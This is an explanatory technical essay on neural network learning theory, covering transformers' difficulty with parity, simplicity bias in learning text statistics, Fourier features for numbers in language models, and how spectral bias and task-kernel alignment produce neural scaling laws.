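Transformers can represent parity for inputs of any length. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed one by hand that does this, but they could not get training to find such a solution. Hahn and Rofin argue, starting from how attention combines its inputs, that training fails because these solutions are extremely fragile.

Attention takes averages. If a position averages over 100 bits, changing one of them moves the average by only 0.02. For parity, that change has to move the final output by 2, from +1 to −1, so the network must amplify it about a hundredfold, and more for longer strings. Some of the amplification can come from very large weights. The other source is layer normalization, which divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation. If the activations are almost equal, their standard deviation is close to zero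 and the division greatly magnifies the differences between them.

Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer can't avoid both. For a function f on strings of length n,

C · E[B²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where B is the total amplification from layer normalization, E is the average over inputs, C is a constant that grows with the size of the weights, as(f) is the average sensitivity and H is the number of attention heads, the units that each compute a separate average. For parity, as(f) = n, so the right-hand side grows roughly as √n. For majority, as(f) grows as √n and the bound demands nothing extra on average.

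Strong amplification depends on many numbers being almost exactly equal. A small random change to the weights destroys that near-equality, which reduces the amplification and with it the sensitivity, so the network computes a different function. The loss therefore rises steeply in almost every direction around such a solution. Sharpness measures this as the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. For functions with outputs of ±1, the sharpness on very long strings is at least the average sensitivity divided by the string length, as(f)/n, minus a term that is negligible in wide networks. For parity this is about 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs zero, so even a tiny random change to the weights ruins the answer once the strings are long enough. For majority the bound shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer.

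This also explains a well-known failure of length generalization, in which a transformer learns parity on short strings but fails on longer ones. Small deviations from the exact solution don't change the model's answers at the training length, but they make it fail when the strings are longer.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length when the target function was parity. It was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose, when the target was majority, the first bit or the mean. In training runs on 25-bit parity, the loss fell suddenly just as the sharpness jumped. They also trained networks to fit random functions on part of the 1,024 strings of ten bits. The networks generalized to the remaining strings with functions less sensitive than the targets, and solutions for these simpler functions lay in flatter regions of the loss landscape.

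The networks in the 25-bit runs did reach a steep solution, so steepness alone doesn't prevent training from succeeding. As the paper acknowledges, the theorem describes the loss landscape around a solution and not the path that gradient descent takes. It also holds only in the limit of long strings, and only for transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models let a position attend only to earlier ones.

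In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) replace the average with the full sensitivity profile, which records how many strings have each level of sensitivity. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has some strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length. Parity has none, so the weight settings that compute it at all lengths have zero volume in the space of possible weights. A function chosen at random has a zero-sensitivity string only about 63% of the time, so the greater number of simple functions doesn't fully explain the transformer result.

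The same theorem also applies to the function that returns the first bit, which has no zero-sensitivity strings because changing that bit always changes the answer. The theory therefore puts this function in the same class as parity and predicts that transformers can't learn it, but in the paper's own experiments they learn it reliably at moderate lengths. Sparse parity is also in this class, and Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned it from 40-bit strings.

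Kövér and colleagues reply that the prediction concerns only sufficiently long strings. For a transformer with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the size of LLaMA 7B, the theorem guarantees about N⁵⁹ zero-sensitivity strings at length N. Below about 535 bits, fewer strings than that exist, so the guarantee can't hold at those lengths. Another version of the theorem covers networks that add a small constant before dividing in layer normalization, as real implementations do to avoid dividing by zero. In that version, every function that isn't constant eventually fails, including majority. At practical lengths, then, average sensitivity is the better guide to which functions are hard for transformers, because it distinguishes the first bit from parity, unlike the newer theory. Without the small constant, majority may fill a positive volume of weight space, which would explain why transformers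 learn it, but this is still a conjecture.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

A transformer that finds parity hard in one go can learn it easily if it writes down running results. Take the string 1, 0, 1, 1 and let the network write after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). It writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last of these is the answer. In the ±1 notation, each step computes

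tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁xᵢ,

which is a product of degree 2 however long the string is. Only two symbols matter at any step, the previous result and the next bit, so the sensitivity is 2. One function of degree n has become n functions of degree 2.

Hahn and Rofin prove that the same method works for any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The sensitivity of each written step stays bounded as the string grows. When they trained a transformer to write out parity this way, sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. The written steps act as an external memory, giving the transformer the one advantage the LSTM had.

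The network is as biased as before, but it now has a different target that suits the bias. This requires training data that includes the intermediate steps, or some other way for the network to find useful ones. The computation also needs as many steps as there are symbols, so it loses some of the speed of processing all positions in parallel.

### From single words to longer patterns

Real text is too complicated for anyone to write down its Fourier expansion, so researchers have studied the order in which models learn the statistics of text. The simplest statistic is how often each word occurs, followed by how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs, then each triple. These are called n-gram frequencies, where n is the number of words. A single word is a unigram and a pair is a bigram.

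The idea came from work on images by Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), who found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image classifiers at first rely on the means and pairwise correlations of pixels and use higher-order statistics only later. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) makes the connection to text exact. If each token is encoded as a list of zeros with a 1 in that token's place, how often a pair of tokens occurs is the average of a product of two entries, and how often a triple occurs is the average of a product of three. The order of an n-gram is therefore the number of factors in a product, as degree is for bits. However, order describes the data, while degree describes the learned function. For example, a model that predicts each token from the one before it has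 learned second-order statistics, but its prediction depends on only one earlier token.

Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of nonsense text, one that matched ordinary text only in its unigram frequencies and one that matched it only in its bigram frequencies. They then measured how well the Pythia language models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, predicted each kind at successive stages of training on ordinary text. The loss reached its lowest point on the unigram text first and then on the bigram text, both within the first few hundred steps. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models' predictions had begun to rely on longer patterns that the nonsense text lacked.

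Then it fell again, at least in the larger models. By this stage their predictions improved further into a passage, so they seem to have inferred from the nonsense itself what kind of text it was. The evidence for this is only that the two changes happened at the same time. The second fall does show that learning later patterns need not erase earlier ones permanently.

Word counts can only capture interactions among a few words, because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, reached higher orders by building transformers that can't represent interactions among more than a set number of tokens. With m layers, the limit is 2^(m−1) + 1, so two, four and six layers give 3, 9 and 33 tokens. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's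 stories, and used them to rewrite stories from the test set, producing copies that keep only interactions up to a known order.

Next they trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and tested it on the copies. When the loss first began to fall, it fell equally on all the copies. It then levelled off after 10,000 steps on the 3-token copy and after 30,000 on the 9-token copy, but was still falling at 100,000 on the 33-token copy. A small model that predicts the next word showed the same pattern, with the low-order losses flat after 500 steps. Rende and colleagues say the main weakness is the sampling procedure, which might leave traces of higher-order structure in the copies. Such traces would make the copies more alike, so they are unlikely to explain why the losses levelled off at different times.

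The largest follow-up, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), covers 1,418 checkpoints from many models. It compared the probabilities that the models gave to words in real sentences with n-gram probabilities from the models' own training data. The models matched unigrams best early in training, then bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As they came to match longer n-grams, they matched shorter ones less closely, and this decline was greater in larger models. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

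The same order appeared in Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running memory through the text instead of using attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained these and transformers on identical data, and from step 80 onwards the three architectures' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. Transformers and LSTMs had differed a good deal in their sensitivity on bits, but these three agreed closely on text, so the learning order probably doesn't come from anything specific to transformers. Much of it may come from the text itself, because a pair of words occurs at least as often as any longer phrase that contains it. A model therefore sees more examples of short patterns and gets a stronger training signal from them. The comparison used models of 130 to 169 million parameters trained for 4,000 steps, which is long enough to show only the early phases.

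The link to spectral bias is looser for text than for curves. With curves, Rahaman and colleagues could rule out the heights of the waves as the cause of the learning order. None of the text studies made long patterns more common than short ones, so they can't show whether networks learn simple patterns first because of a bias in the network or because those patterns are more common in the data.

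### Networks that build their own Fourier features

A language model receives a number as a token like any other, and the input doesn't encode that 108 comes after 107 or that both are less than 500. Models learn this order from text, and they learn to represent numbers partly with sine waves.

Waves are useful for arithmetic that wraps around. Adding modulo p means keeping only the remainder after division by p, as a clock does with hours. Represent a number a by the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), for some whole number k, which is a position on a dial. Since

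cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

the network can get the dial position of a sum from products of the waves for the two numbers, and the dial wraps around at p by itself. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition used particular Fourier components to solve it. Nobody had supplied them.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found something similar in ordinary addition. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as questions in English. It got 99.74% of new sums right. Halfway through the layers, its provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model was approximating the answer first and correcting it in later layers.

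The approximation uses slow waves along the number line and the correction uses fast ones, mainly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the slow waves peak near 108. The wave of period 2 peaks at even numbers, and the wave of period 10 peaks at numbers ending in 8. Of the numbers close to 108, only 108 itself is at a peak of both fast waves. Neither kind of wave is enough alone, because a slow wave's peak is too broad to single out one number and a fast wave's sharp peak repeats every few numbers. When Zhou and colleagues removed the fast waves from the feed-forward layers, or the slow waves from the attention layers, accuracy didn't change. This suggests that the feed-forward layers mainly supply the approximate size, and the attention layers mainly supply the remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10.

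When trained on addition from random weights, the same network developed only the slow waves and was less accurate. This looks like the classic spectral bias along the number line, where the last digit is a high-frequency function. When Zhou and colleagues gave the untrained network the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) from a pre-trained model, it reached perfect accuracy on the test sums. Those embeddings already contained strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10. They served the same purpose for addition as hand-made Fourier features do for pictures, but came from earlier training on text.

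Later work suggests that this is common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared number embeddings across several families of models and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, recurrent networks and even older word embeddings.

But a peak in the spectrum doesn't guarantee that a model can use the wave. *Convergent Evolution* proves that a few sharp peaks are necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read off a number's remainder. Suppose an embedding contained the cosine of period 10 but not the matching sine. Its spectrum would have a clean peak, yet numbers ending in 1 and 9 would look identical, because they have the same cosine. Whether a model learns waves that a linear classifier can use depends on the data, the architecture,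 the optimizer and how the tokenizer splits numbers.

Models learned usable waves from general text, where numbers occur alongside particular words and other numbers. They also learned them from addition problems whose numbers span several tokens, but not from problems whose numbers are single tokens. This fits the failure of the network that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch, which used only single-token numbers. The difference makes sense because the last token of a multi-token sum is itself a sum modulo a power of ten, so training to predict it rewards the waves directly.

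Feature learning can therefore create the encoding that coordinate networks had to be given, but it doesn't always do so. When Tancik and colleagues tried to train the frequencies of their Fourier features, the frequencies hardly changed. Learning the encoding may be easier for a language model because each number has its own freely adjustable embedding, so a wave can form through many separate adjustments without any frequency having to shift. Even so, the network trained only on single-token addition never learned the fast waves, although they would have given it perfect accuracy.

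## How could fast and slow components produce a scaling law?

A scaling law is a steady fall in a network's test loss as developers add data, parameters or training time. Usually, the loss above some minimum is proportional to a power of the resource, such as t^(−0.25) for training time t. The size of that power, here 0.25, is the scaling exponent, and the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Under spectral bias, the error in each mode shrinks exponentially, which bends sharply downwards on the same axes. But a network with many modes is always partway through learning some of them, and with the right mix of speeds, the exponentials add up to something very close to a power law.

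### From two spectra to one exponent

Number the modes from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and suppose that the eigenvalue of mode k is k^(−a). The target's power in a mode is the squared error that the mode contributes before the network has learned any of it. Suppose that this is k^(−b), with b greater than 1 so that the total is finite. The exponent a depends on the network and its inputs, while b also depends on the task. (Papers in this field write the two exponents in several other ways.)

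With a fixed kernel and a learning rate of 1, the squared error in mode k at time t is

k^(−b) exp(−2k^(−a)t).

This is close to zero if k^(−a)t is much larger than 1, and has hardly changed if k^(−a)t is much smaller than 1. The boundary lies near mode K = t^(1/a). The remaining loss is roughly the power in all the modes beyond K:

L(t) ≈ Σ_{k>K} k^(−b) ≈ K^(−(b−1))/(b − 1) ∝ t^(−(b−1)/a).

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, derive the law for training time in this way.

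If a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Training ten times as long then reduces the loss to 10^(−0.25), or 56%, of its earlier value, and halving the loss takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much training. Adding up the exponentials, instead of assuming a sharp boundary, gives 18% of the initial loss at t = 100, 10% at t = 1,000 and 5.8% at t = 10,000. Between the first and last of these times, the boundary moves from mode 10 to mode 100. The gradual cut-off changes the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent.

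Basri and colleagues found that a = 2 for a ReLU network with inputs on a circle. If the target function jumps between two values, its waves have heights proportional to 1/k, so b = 2 and the exponent is 0.5. If the target is a continuous zigzag, the heights are proportional to 1/k², so b = 4 and the exponent is 1.5. Halving the loss takes four times as much training for the jump, but about 1.6 times as much for the zigzag. The same network can therefore have very different scaling exponents on different tasks.

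The derivation assumes squared error, targets without noise, small steps and a kernel that stays fixed. It also assumes that both spectra follow power laws, without explaining why they would. A power law in training time doesn't prove that they do, because exponential spectra can produce one too. If the eigenvalues fall as e^(−ck) and the target's power as e^(−gk), the network has learned about (ln t)/c modes by time t, and the loss falls as t^(−g/c). When data is the limit, however, exponential spectra make the loss fall exponentially with the number of examples. Varying several resources is therefore a better test of whether the spectra follow power laws than varying one.

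### Limits on data

If training continues until the network fits every example, the number of examples p limits which modes it can learn. With a fixed kernel, p examples give p conditions on the learned function, which is roughly enough to determine the first p modes. The loss from the remaining modes is then proportional to p^(−(b−1)). In the worked case, this is p^(−0.5), so ten times the data leaves 32% of the loss, and halving the loss takes four times the data.

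Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived this law in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* from a formula for the error in each mode. The full exponent is the smaller of b − 1 and 2a, but 2a is smaller only for very easy tasks. The error in any single mode eventually falls as 1/p², much faster than the total. The total falls slowly because there are always more modes that the data doesn't yet determine.

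With a fixed penalty on large weights, the network learns a mode well only if p times its eigenvalue is larger than the penalty. The boundary is then at p^(1/a), and the exponent drops to (b − 1)/a, the same as for training time. The exponents match because a fixed penalty and a limited training time both hold back the modes with small eigenvalues. In the worked case, halving the loss takes 16 times the data instead of four.

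The 2020 theory is a non-rigorous calculation of average performance that uses methods from statistical physics. Experiments tested it on kernel methods and on ordinary networks with up to 10,000 hidden units. On 8,000 handwritten digits, a network's error closely followed the predicted curve. In some other experiments, the error fell in steps instead of along a straight line. With inputs of 20 random coordinates and a Gaussian kernel, it dropped sharply at about 20 examples and again at about 210, which are the numbers of modes of degree 1 and degree 2. All modes of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, so they are learned from about the same number of examples. Real data has a smoother spread of eigenvalues, which a smooth power law depends on.

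### Alignment of target and kernel

The exponent b measures how well the kernel suits the task. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan call this fit task-model alignment and measure it by the cumulative power C(k), the share of the target's total power in the first k modes. For noise-free data from the same source, a target with a higher C(k) than another at every k has a lower relative error for any number of examples. In the power-law case, the share outside the first k modes, 1 − C(k), falls as k^(−(b−1)).

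They compared two tasks on handwritten digits, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9, using the NTK of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two sets of images, but the error on 0 and 1 fell much faster as the number of examples grew. The cumulative power explained the difference, because it rose faster for 0 and 1. MNIST and CIFAR-10 likewise had similar eigenvalues under a Gaussian kernel but very different cumulative powers. So the eigenvalues alone cannot predict a learning curve, because two tasks can have nearly the same a but quite different values of b.

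Noise in the labels can interrupt the steady fall in error. When Canatar and his co-authors added such noise, the error on both datasets rose to a peak at an intermediate number of examples before falling again. The error from missing modes kept shrinking throughout, and the peak came entirely from how the fitted function varied with the particular noisy examples in the training set. Stronger regularization reduces the peak. Parts of a target that the kernel cannot express have the same effect as noise.

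### Limits on model size

A random-feature model shows what happens when parameters are scarce. It passes the input through a fixed random layer and trains only the weights that combine the layer's outputs, called features. With N features, the model can produce at most N independent patterns. Each feature is a random mixture of all the modes, but modes with large eigenvalues contribute most, so the model captures roughly the N modes with the largest eigenvalues. With unlimited data and training, the loss is therefore proportional to N^(−(b−1)), the same law as for data.

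Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, showed that this match between data and model size comes from a symmetry. In a linear model, random features and random training points play interchangeable roles in the formula for the loss. Their target gives every feature a random weight of the same typical size, so the target's power in each mode is proportional to that mode's eigenvalue. This is the special case b = a, where both exponents equal a − 1.

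They also give a geometric reason for power laws. Suppose the inputs fill a smooth surface of dimension d inside a much larger space. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples on this surface takes 2^d times as many examples, so the distance shrinks as p^(−1/d), where p is the number of examples. If the network fits the target with flat pieces, its error is proportional to the square of that distance. The loss is the squared error, so it is proportional to the fourth power of the distance and falls as p^(−4/d). Ten times the data reduces the loss to 10% of its original value when d = 4, but only to 56% when d = 16.

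The geometric and spectral arguments agree because the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel fall at a rate set by the dimension, d. If the kernel has t continuous derivatives, the nth eigenvalue falls at least as fast as n^(−(1+t/d)). Basri and colleagues' law for ReLU networks has the same form. On a sphere in D coordinates, whose surface has dimension D − 1, the eigenvalues fall as k^(−D) with degree k. There are on the order of k^(D−1) modes up to degree k, so the nth largest eigenvalue falls as n^(−D/(D−1)), which equals n^(−(1+1/(D−1))).

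In experiments where one network generated the targets for another, Bahri and colleagues could choose the dimension d, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. On standard image datasets, where they had to estimate the dimension, the relation was much less clear. The exponent there was more sensitive to the images than to the labels. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it a lot, while merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer classes hardly affected it. This is a little surprising if the exponent depends on how the target is spread over the modes. However, merging classes may barely change the tail of that spread, and these networks weren't in the kernel regime anyway.

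Some power laws of this kind come from averaging out random variation, not from the tail. When data is plentiful compared with parameters, the loss approaches the best value for that model, and the gap shrinks as 1/p, where p is the number of training examples. When a network is very wide compared with its dataset, the gap to the infinitely wide network shrinks as one over the width. Bahri and colleagues found exponents of about 1 in both cases for many architectures and datasets. We may therefore learn very little about the task from an exponent near 1.

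Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied when a power law in model size or data has to end. They generate data from a hidden space with a limited number of directions, whose strengths follow a power law. Their account requires a nonlinear layer, because a linear model of a 784-pixel image has only 784 modes, however many parameters it has. Nonlinear random features continue the power law well beyond that number. The loss levels off once the number of features or examples exceeds the size of the hidden space. They knew of no experiment on language models that had reached this point, and nobody knows the size of the hidden space for real text or images.

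They also found that, with suitable regularization and unlimited training, it is best to increase parameters and examples in equal proportion. Each new example reveals one more direction in the hidden space, and the model needs one more parameter to store it.

### Dividing a compute budget

In this theory, the training time needed to learn more modes grows faster than the number of examples or parameters needed. With a = 2, learning the first 100 modes takes on the order of 100 examples and 100 parameters, but 10,000 units of training time. Bordelon and colleagues combined all three limits in one model and worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training time. They take compute C to be N × t and assume unlimited data.

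The best choice balances the two losses. A model that is too small finishes learning everything it can represent and then wastes the remaining steps. One that is too large has room for modes it never gets time to learn. Setting N^(−(b−1)) equal to t^(−(b−1)/a) gives N = t^(1/a), and therefore

N ∝ C^(1/(1+a)), t ∝ C^(a/(1+a)), L ∝ C^(−(b−1)/(1+a)).

In the worked case, the loss falls with compute C as C^(−1/6). Using ten times the compute reduces the loss to 68% of its previous value. Halving the loss takes 64 times the compute, for a model four times as large and 16 times as much training. The closer a is to 1, the more evenly model size and training should grow.

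The same model explains why several small networks are a poor substitute for one large one. Averaging the small networks' outputs cancels their random differences, but the average still lacks the modes that networks of their size can't learn.

Bordelon and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. The kernel's eigenvalues at the start of training fell with an exponent of about 2, and the unexplained share of the target fell as only k^(−0.15). The formula then gives a compute exponent of 0.15/3 = 0.05, at which halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. When they trained a linearized version of the network, in which the kernel can't change, as the formula assumes, the loss closely followed this prediction. Ordinary training, which people would actually use, gave a substantially better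 exponent.

Two further effects can alter the best division of compute even when the kernel is fixed. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a random-feature model trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few fresh examples. Random mixing leaves a small part of the strongest modes spread across many slow ones, and this part takes a long time to learn. The random choice of examples also adds noise to every step. Depending on a and b, the loss curve has one of four main shapes. The simple balance above holds for the worked case, where b is less than a + 1. When b lies between a + 1 and 2a, the spread-out part decides when to stop, and it is always better to buy a larger model than to continue training until that part is gone. When b is above 2a, noise also matters, so a different training algorithm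 could change the exponent. (These conditions are for a > 1, and smaller values of a give further cases.)

The paper warns that even in this simple model, the measured exponents were still drifting at the largest sizes that a day on one A100, a powerful AI chip, could reach. For one choice of spectra, simulations gave an exponent of 0.648, close to the theoretical value of 0.643, but agreement near the boundaries between cases can require far larger models. A line that is straight over a few factors of ten may therefore change slope later.

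Most of this analysis assumes a constant learning rate. Paquette and colleagues find that the largest stable rate is best in the three cases just described, but not in some cases with smaller a. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) studies schedules, which vary the rate during training, also for a random-feature model.

### What changes when the network learns features

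The main weakness of all these derivations is that they assume a fixed kernel. In the CIFAR-5M experiment, the ordinary network's kernel changed throughout training, and the network learned faster than the theory allows. An account of scaling in practical networks has to include this change.

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the random-feature model by letting the feature layer train too, at a speed γ. Setting γ to zero recovers the fixed kernel. For any positive γ, the exponent for training time improves if the task is hard for the initial kernel and stays the same if it is easy.

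A task is "hard" here if representing the target exactly with the initial features would require output weights whose squares sum to infinity. Patterns with small eigenvalues need large weights because the features contain little of them. The squared weight for mode k is its power divided by its eigenvalue, or k^(a−b), and the sum over all modes is finite only if b > a + 1. The task is therefore hard when b < a + 1, or equivalently when the fixed-kernel exponent r = (b − 1)/a is less than 1. The jump on the circle is hard (r = 0.5), but the zigzag is not (r = 1.5). Tasks measured on real datasets are usually hard.

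On a hard task, the weights keep growing as the network learns more modes. In a network with trainable features, larger output weights also make the features move more, and this enlarges the kernel and speeds up the remaining modes. If the loss falls as t^(−s), the theory finds that the kernel grows as t^(1−s). Training for time t then has the same effect as training for time t^(2−s) with a fixed kernel. The loss is therefore proportional to t^(−r(2−s)), which has to match the t^(−s) assumed at the start. So

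s = r(2 − s), which gives s = 2r/(1 + r).

When r is above 1, the same reasoning implies that the kernel does not grow, so the exponent does not change. Feature learning can still lower the loss by a constant factor.

The worked case has r = 0.25, so the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Ten times the training now leaves 40% of the loss instead of 56%, and halving the loss takes about 5.7 times the training instead of 16. At t = 10,000, the boundary has reached roughly mode 1,600 instead of mode 100, ignoring constant factors. The exponent grows by a factor of 2/(1 + r), which approaches 2 for the hardest tasks, so a very small exponent stays small. With the CIFAR-5M spectra, the formula raises the time exponent only from 0.075 to about 0.14.

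The exponent for model size doesn't change, because the trained features remain combinations of the initial N. On hard tasks, training has become more productive, so the best model size grows faster with the compute budget C, as C^0.44 instead of C^0.33 in the worked case. The table gives the exponents for compute, with a = 2 in the examples.

| Task | Condition | Example | Fixed kernel | Feature learning |
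|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | b < a + 1 | b = 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Easy | a + 1 < b < 2a | b = 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Very easy | b > 2a | b = 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

To test whether this applies beyond their simplified model, the team trained nonlinear networks with four layers of 512 units on functions on a circle. They controlled the difficulty precisely by changing either the activation or how fast the target's waves shrink with frequency. Raising ReLU to a power makes the eigenvalues fall faster, so the same target becomes harder. In every case, the loss closely followed the predicted power law, and the exponent improved only on hard targets. This is strong support because the prediction used only the initial kernel and the target, while the networks could learn any kind of feature.

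The image results were more mixed. Bordelon and colleagues found that the new exponent fitted well on a million artificial handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, it fitted early training, but networks with strong feature learning later improved faster than the formula predicts. This may be because networks in the theory can only recombine and rescale their initial features, while a deep convolutional network can build new ones. The theory also uses squared error and plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas most modern networks train with a different loss and adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

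The predicted exponent with feature learning always increases with the fixed-kernel exponent, so an architecture that scales better than another with a fixed kernel should also scale better once both learn features. Developers could then compare architectures by examining their kernels before any training, even if the predicted exponents are too low. Bordelon and colleagues suggest this as a quick way to search for architectures, but say the prediction needs much more testing.

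## Do the scaling laws of language models come from this mechanism?

Language models probably move into the spectral tail as they train, but nobody has shown that this produces their scaling laws. The most direct evidence comes from models with at most 134 million parameters. It shows where in the spectrum these models learn, but it doesn't predict how fast their loss falls. Two rival accounts predict exponents without using a kernel. In one, the exponent for training data comes from the statistics of the text, while in the other, the exponents come from the architecture and are the same for almost any text.

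### Locating learning in the spectrum

Adding up how much each mode of the empirical NTK lowers the loss in a small step of gradient descent gives, apart from the learning rate, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights:

‖∇L‖² = Σₖ λₖgₖ²,

where λₖ is the eigenvalue of mode k and gₖ is the mode's share of the gradient with respect to the network's outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues split this sum into three factors. The factor G = Σ gₖ² measures the size of the prediction errors, and Λ = Σ λₖ measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. The remaining factor is the spectral position,

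χ = Σₖ (gₖ²/G)(λₖ/Λ).

Spectral position (χ) is the average normalized eigenvalue of the modes currently reducing the loss, with each mode weighted by its share of the output gradient. For a kernel with three modes whose normalized eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, χ is 0.9 if all the remaining error is in the strongest mode and 0.01 if it is all in the weakest.

Computing χ from this formula would require the whole kernel, which has a row for every output on every example. For a language model with a large vocabulary and a long context, a single batch can produce 100 million rows. But the first equation implies that χ = ‖∇L‖²/(GΛ), which can be computed without the kernel. Training already computes ∇L, the prediction errors give G, and Λ is the sum of the squared gradients of all the outputs, which Nikolaou and colleagues estimate from ten random combinations of outputs. They measure these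 quantities only in short windows, and estimate that this adds 27% to 39% overhead to training.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained eight Llama 2-style transformers, with 1.2 million to 134 million parameters, on SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories. They trained seven more, with 0.1 million to 12.5 million parameters, to predict the next pixel in greyscale CIFAR-5M images. On both tasks, the loss followed a power law in model size. Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, and it fell further in larger models. In the small models it levelled off while training continued. Nikolaou and colleagues call the ability to keep learning from ever smaller eigenvalues "spectral reach", and they attribute the larger models' lower loss to it.

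Under ordinary training settings, a wider network also changes its features at a different rate, which could have confounded this comparison. A control experiment addressed this with muP, a scheme that rescales the starting weights and learning rates so that feature learning is equally strong at every width. Larger models still reached lower spectral positions, but the control covered only small image classifiers, not language models.

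Another experiment tested whether feature learning matters by retraining only the last layer, with the other layers frozen at either trained or random weights. Spectral position was lower with the trained layers at every model size and on both datasets. Λ grew during ordinary training but stayed constant when the random layers were frozen. This growth offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in χ, so the models kept learning faster than they would have with a constant Λ.

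Spectral position (χ) can fall without the error moving into the tail. In the three-mode example, suppose that all the error stays in the strongest mode while feature learning evens out the eigenvalues until each is a third of the total. Spectral position then drops from 0.9 to 0.33. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that χ depends both on where the gradient points and on how concentrated the eigenvalues are. A larger model might therefore have a lower χ simply because its spectrum is flatter.

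They checked directly whether the gradient shifts towards smaller eigenvalues during training, by computing part of the kernel of one 3.8-million-parameter model for a single story. It did shift, but only moderately, which they attribute to the small sample. This supports their interpretation of the fall during training, but it doesn't test their interpretation of the difference between model sizes, which matters more for scaling laws.

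The paper also acknowledges that it includes no intervention that would establish the mechanism, such as holding spectral position fixed during training to see whether the loss stops improving. It does not derive the exponent of the loss from the measured spectra either. The theory of fixed kernels does derive exponents, but from two spectra that nobody has measured in a large language model.

### Predicting the exponent from the text

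*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows. The paper proposes that more text lets a model use words from further back. The prediction depends on two properties of the text, called γ and β (unrelated to earlier uses of these letters).

The exponent γ describes how much extra context helps. Let Hₙ be the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty that remains about the next token when one knows the n tokens before it. It falls towards a floor H∞ as n grows, and the gap shrinks as

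Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

The exponent β describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. For each distance n, a matrix lists how often every pair of tokens in the vocabulary occurs n positions apart, minus the number expected by chance. Its largest singular value, which measures the strongest correlation at that distance, falls as n^(−β).

A model that trains on P tokens sees these correlations through sampling noise of about 1/√P. It can detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than the noise, which is true up to a distance of

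n* = P^(1/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues call this distance the prediction horizon. They assume that the model quickly learns to use everything within the horizon, so that the remaining loss comes mainly from what lies beyond it. The loss is then close to the conditional entropy at n*, and

L − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, the collection of children's stories that Rende and colleagues also used, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or 0.185. With ten times as much text, the horizon becomes 3.7 times as long and the loss above the floor falls by 35%. Halving that loss takes about 42 times as much text. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, and halving the loss above the floor takes about 136 times as much text.

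To test this, they trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text. The exponents fitted to the loss curves agreed with the prediction, within the error. On WikiText this held when they used all eight points, and on TinyStories when they used as many as ten of the first twelve. They also plotted a separate loss curve for each context length n. The curves were very different, but they fell on top of one another once the amount of text was rescaled by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ). This is a more demanding test than matching a single slope, because it depends on γ and β separately and not just on their ratio.

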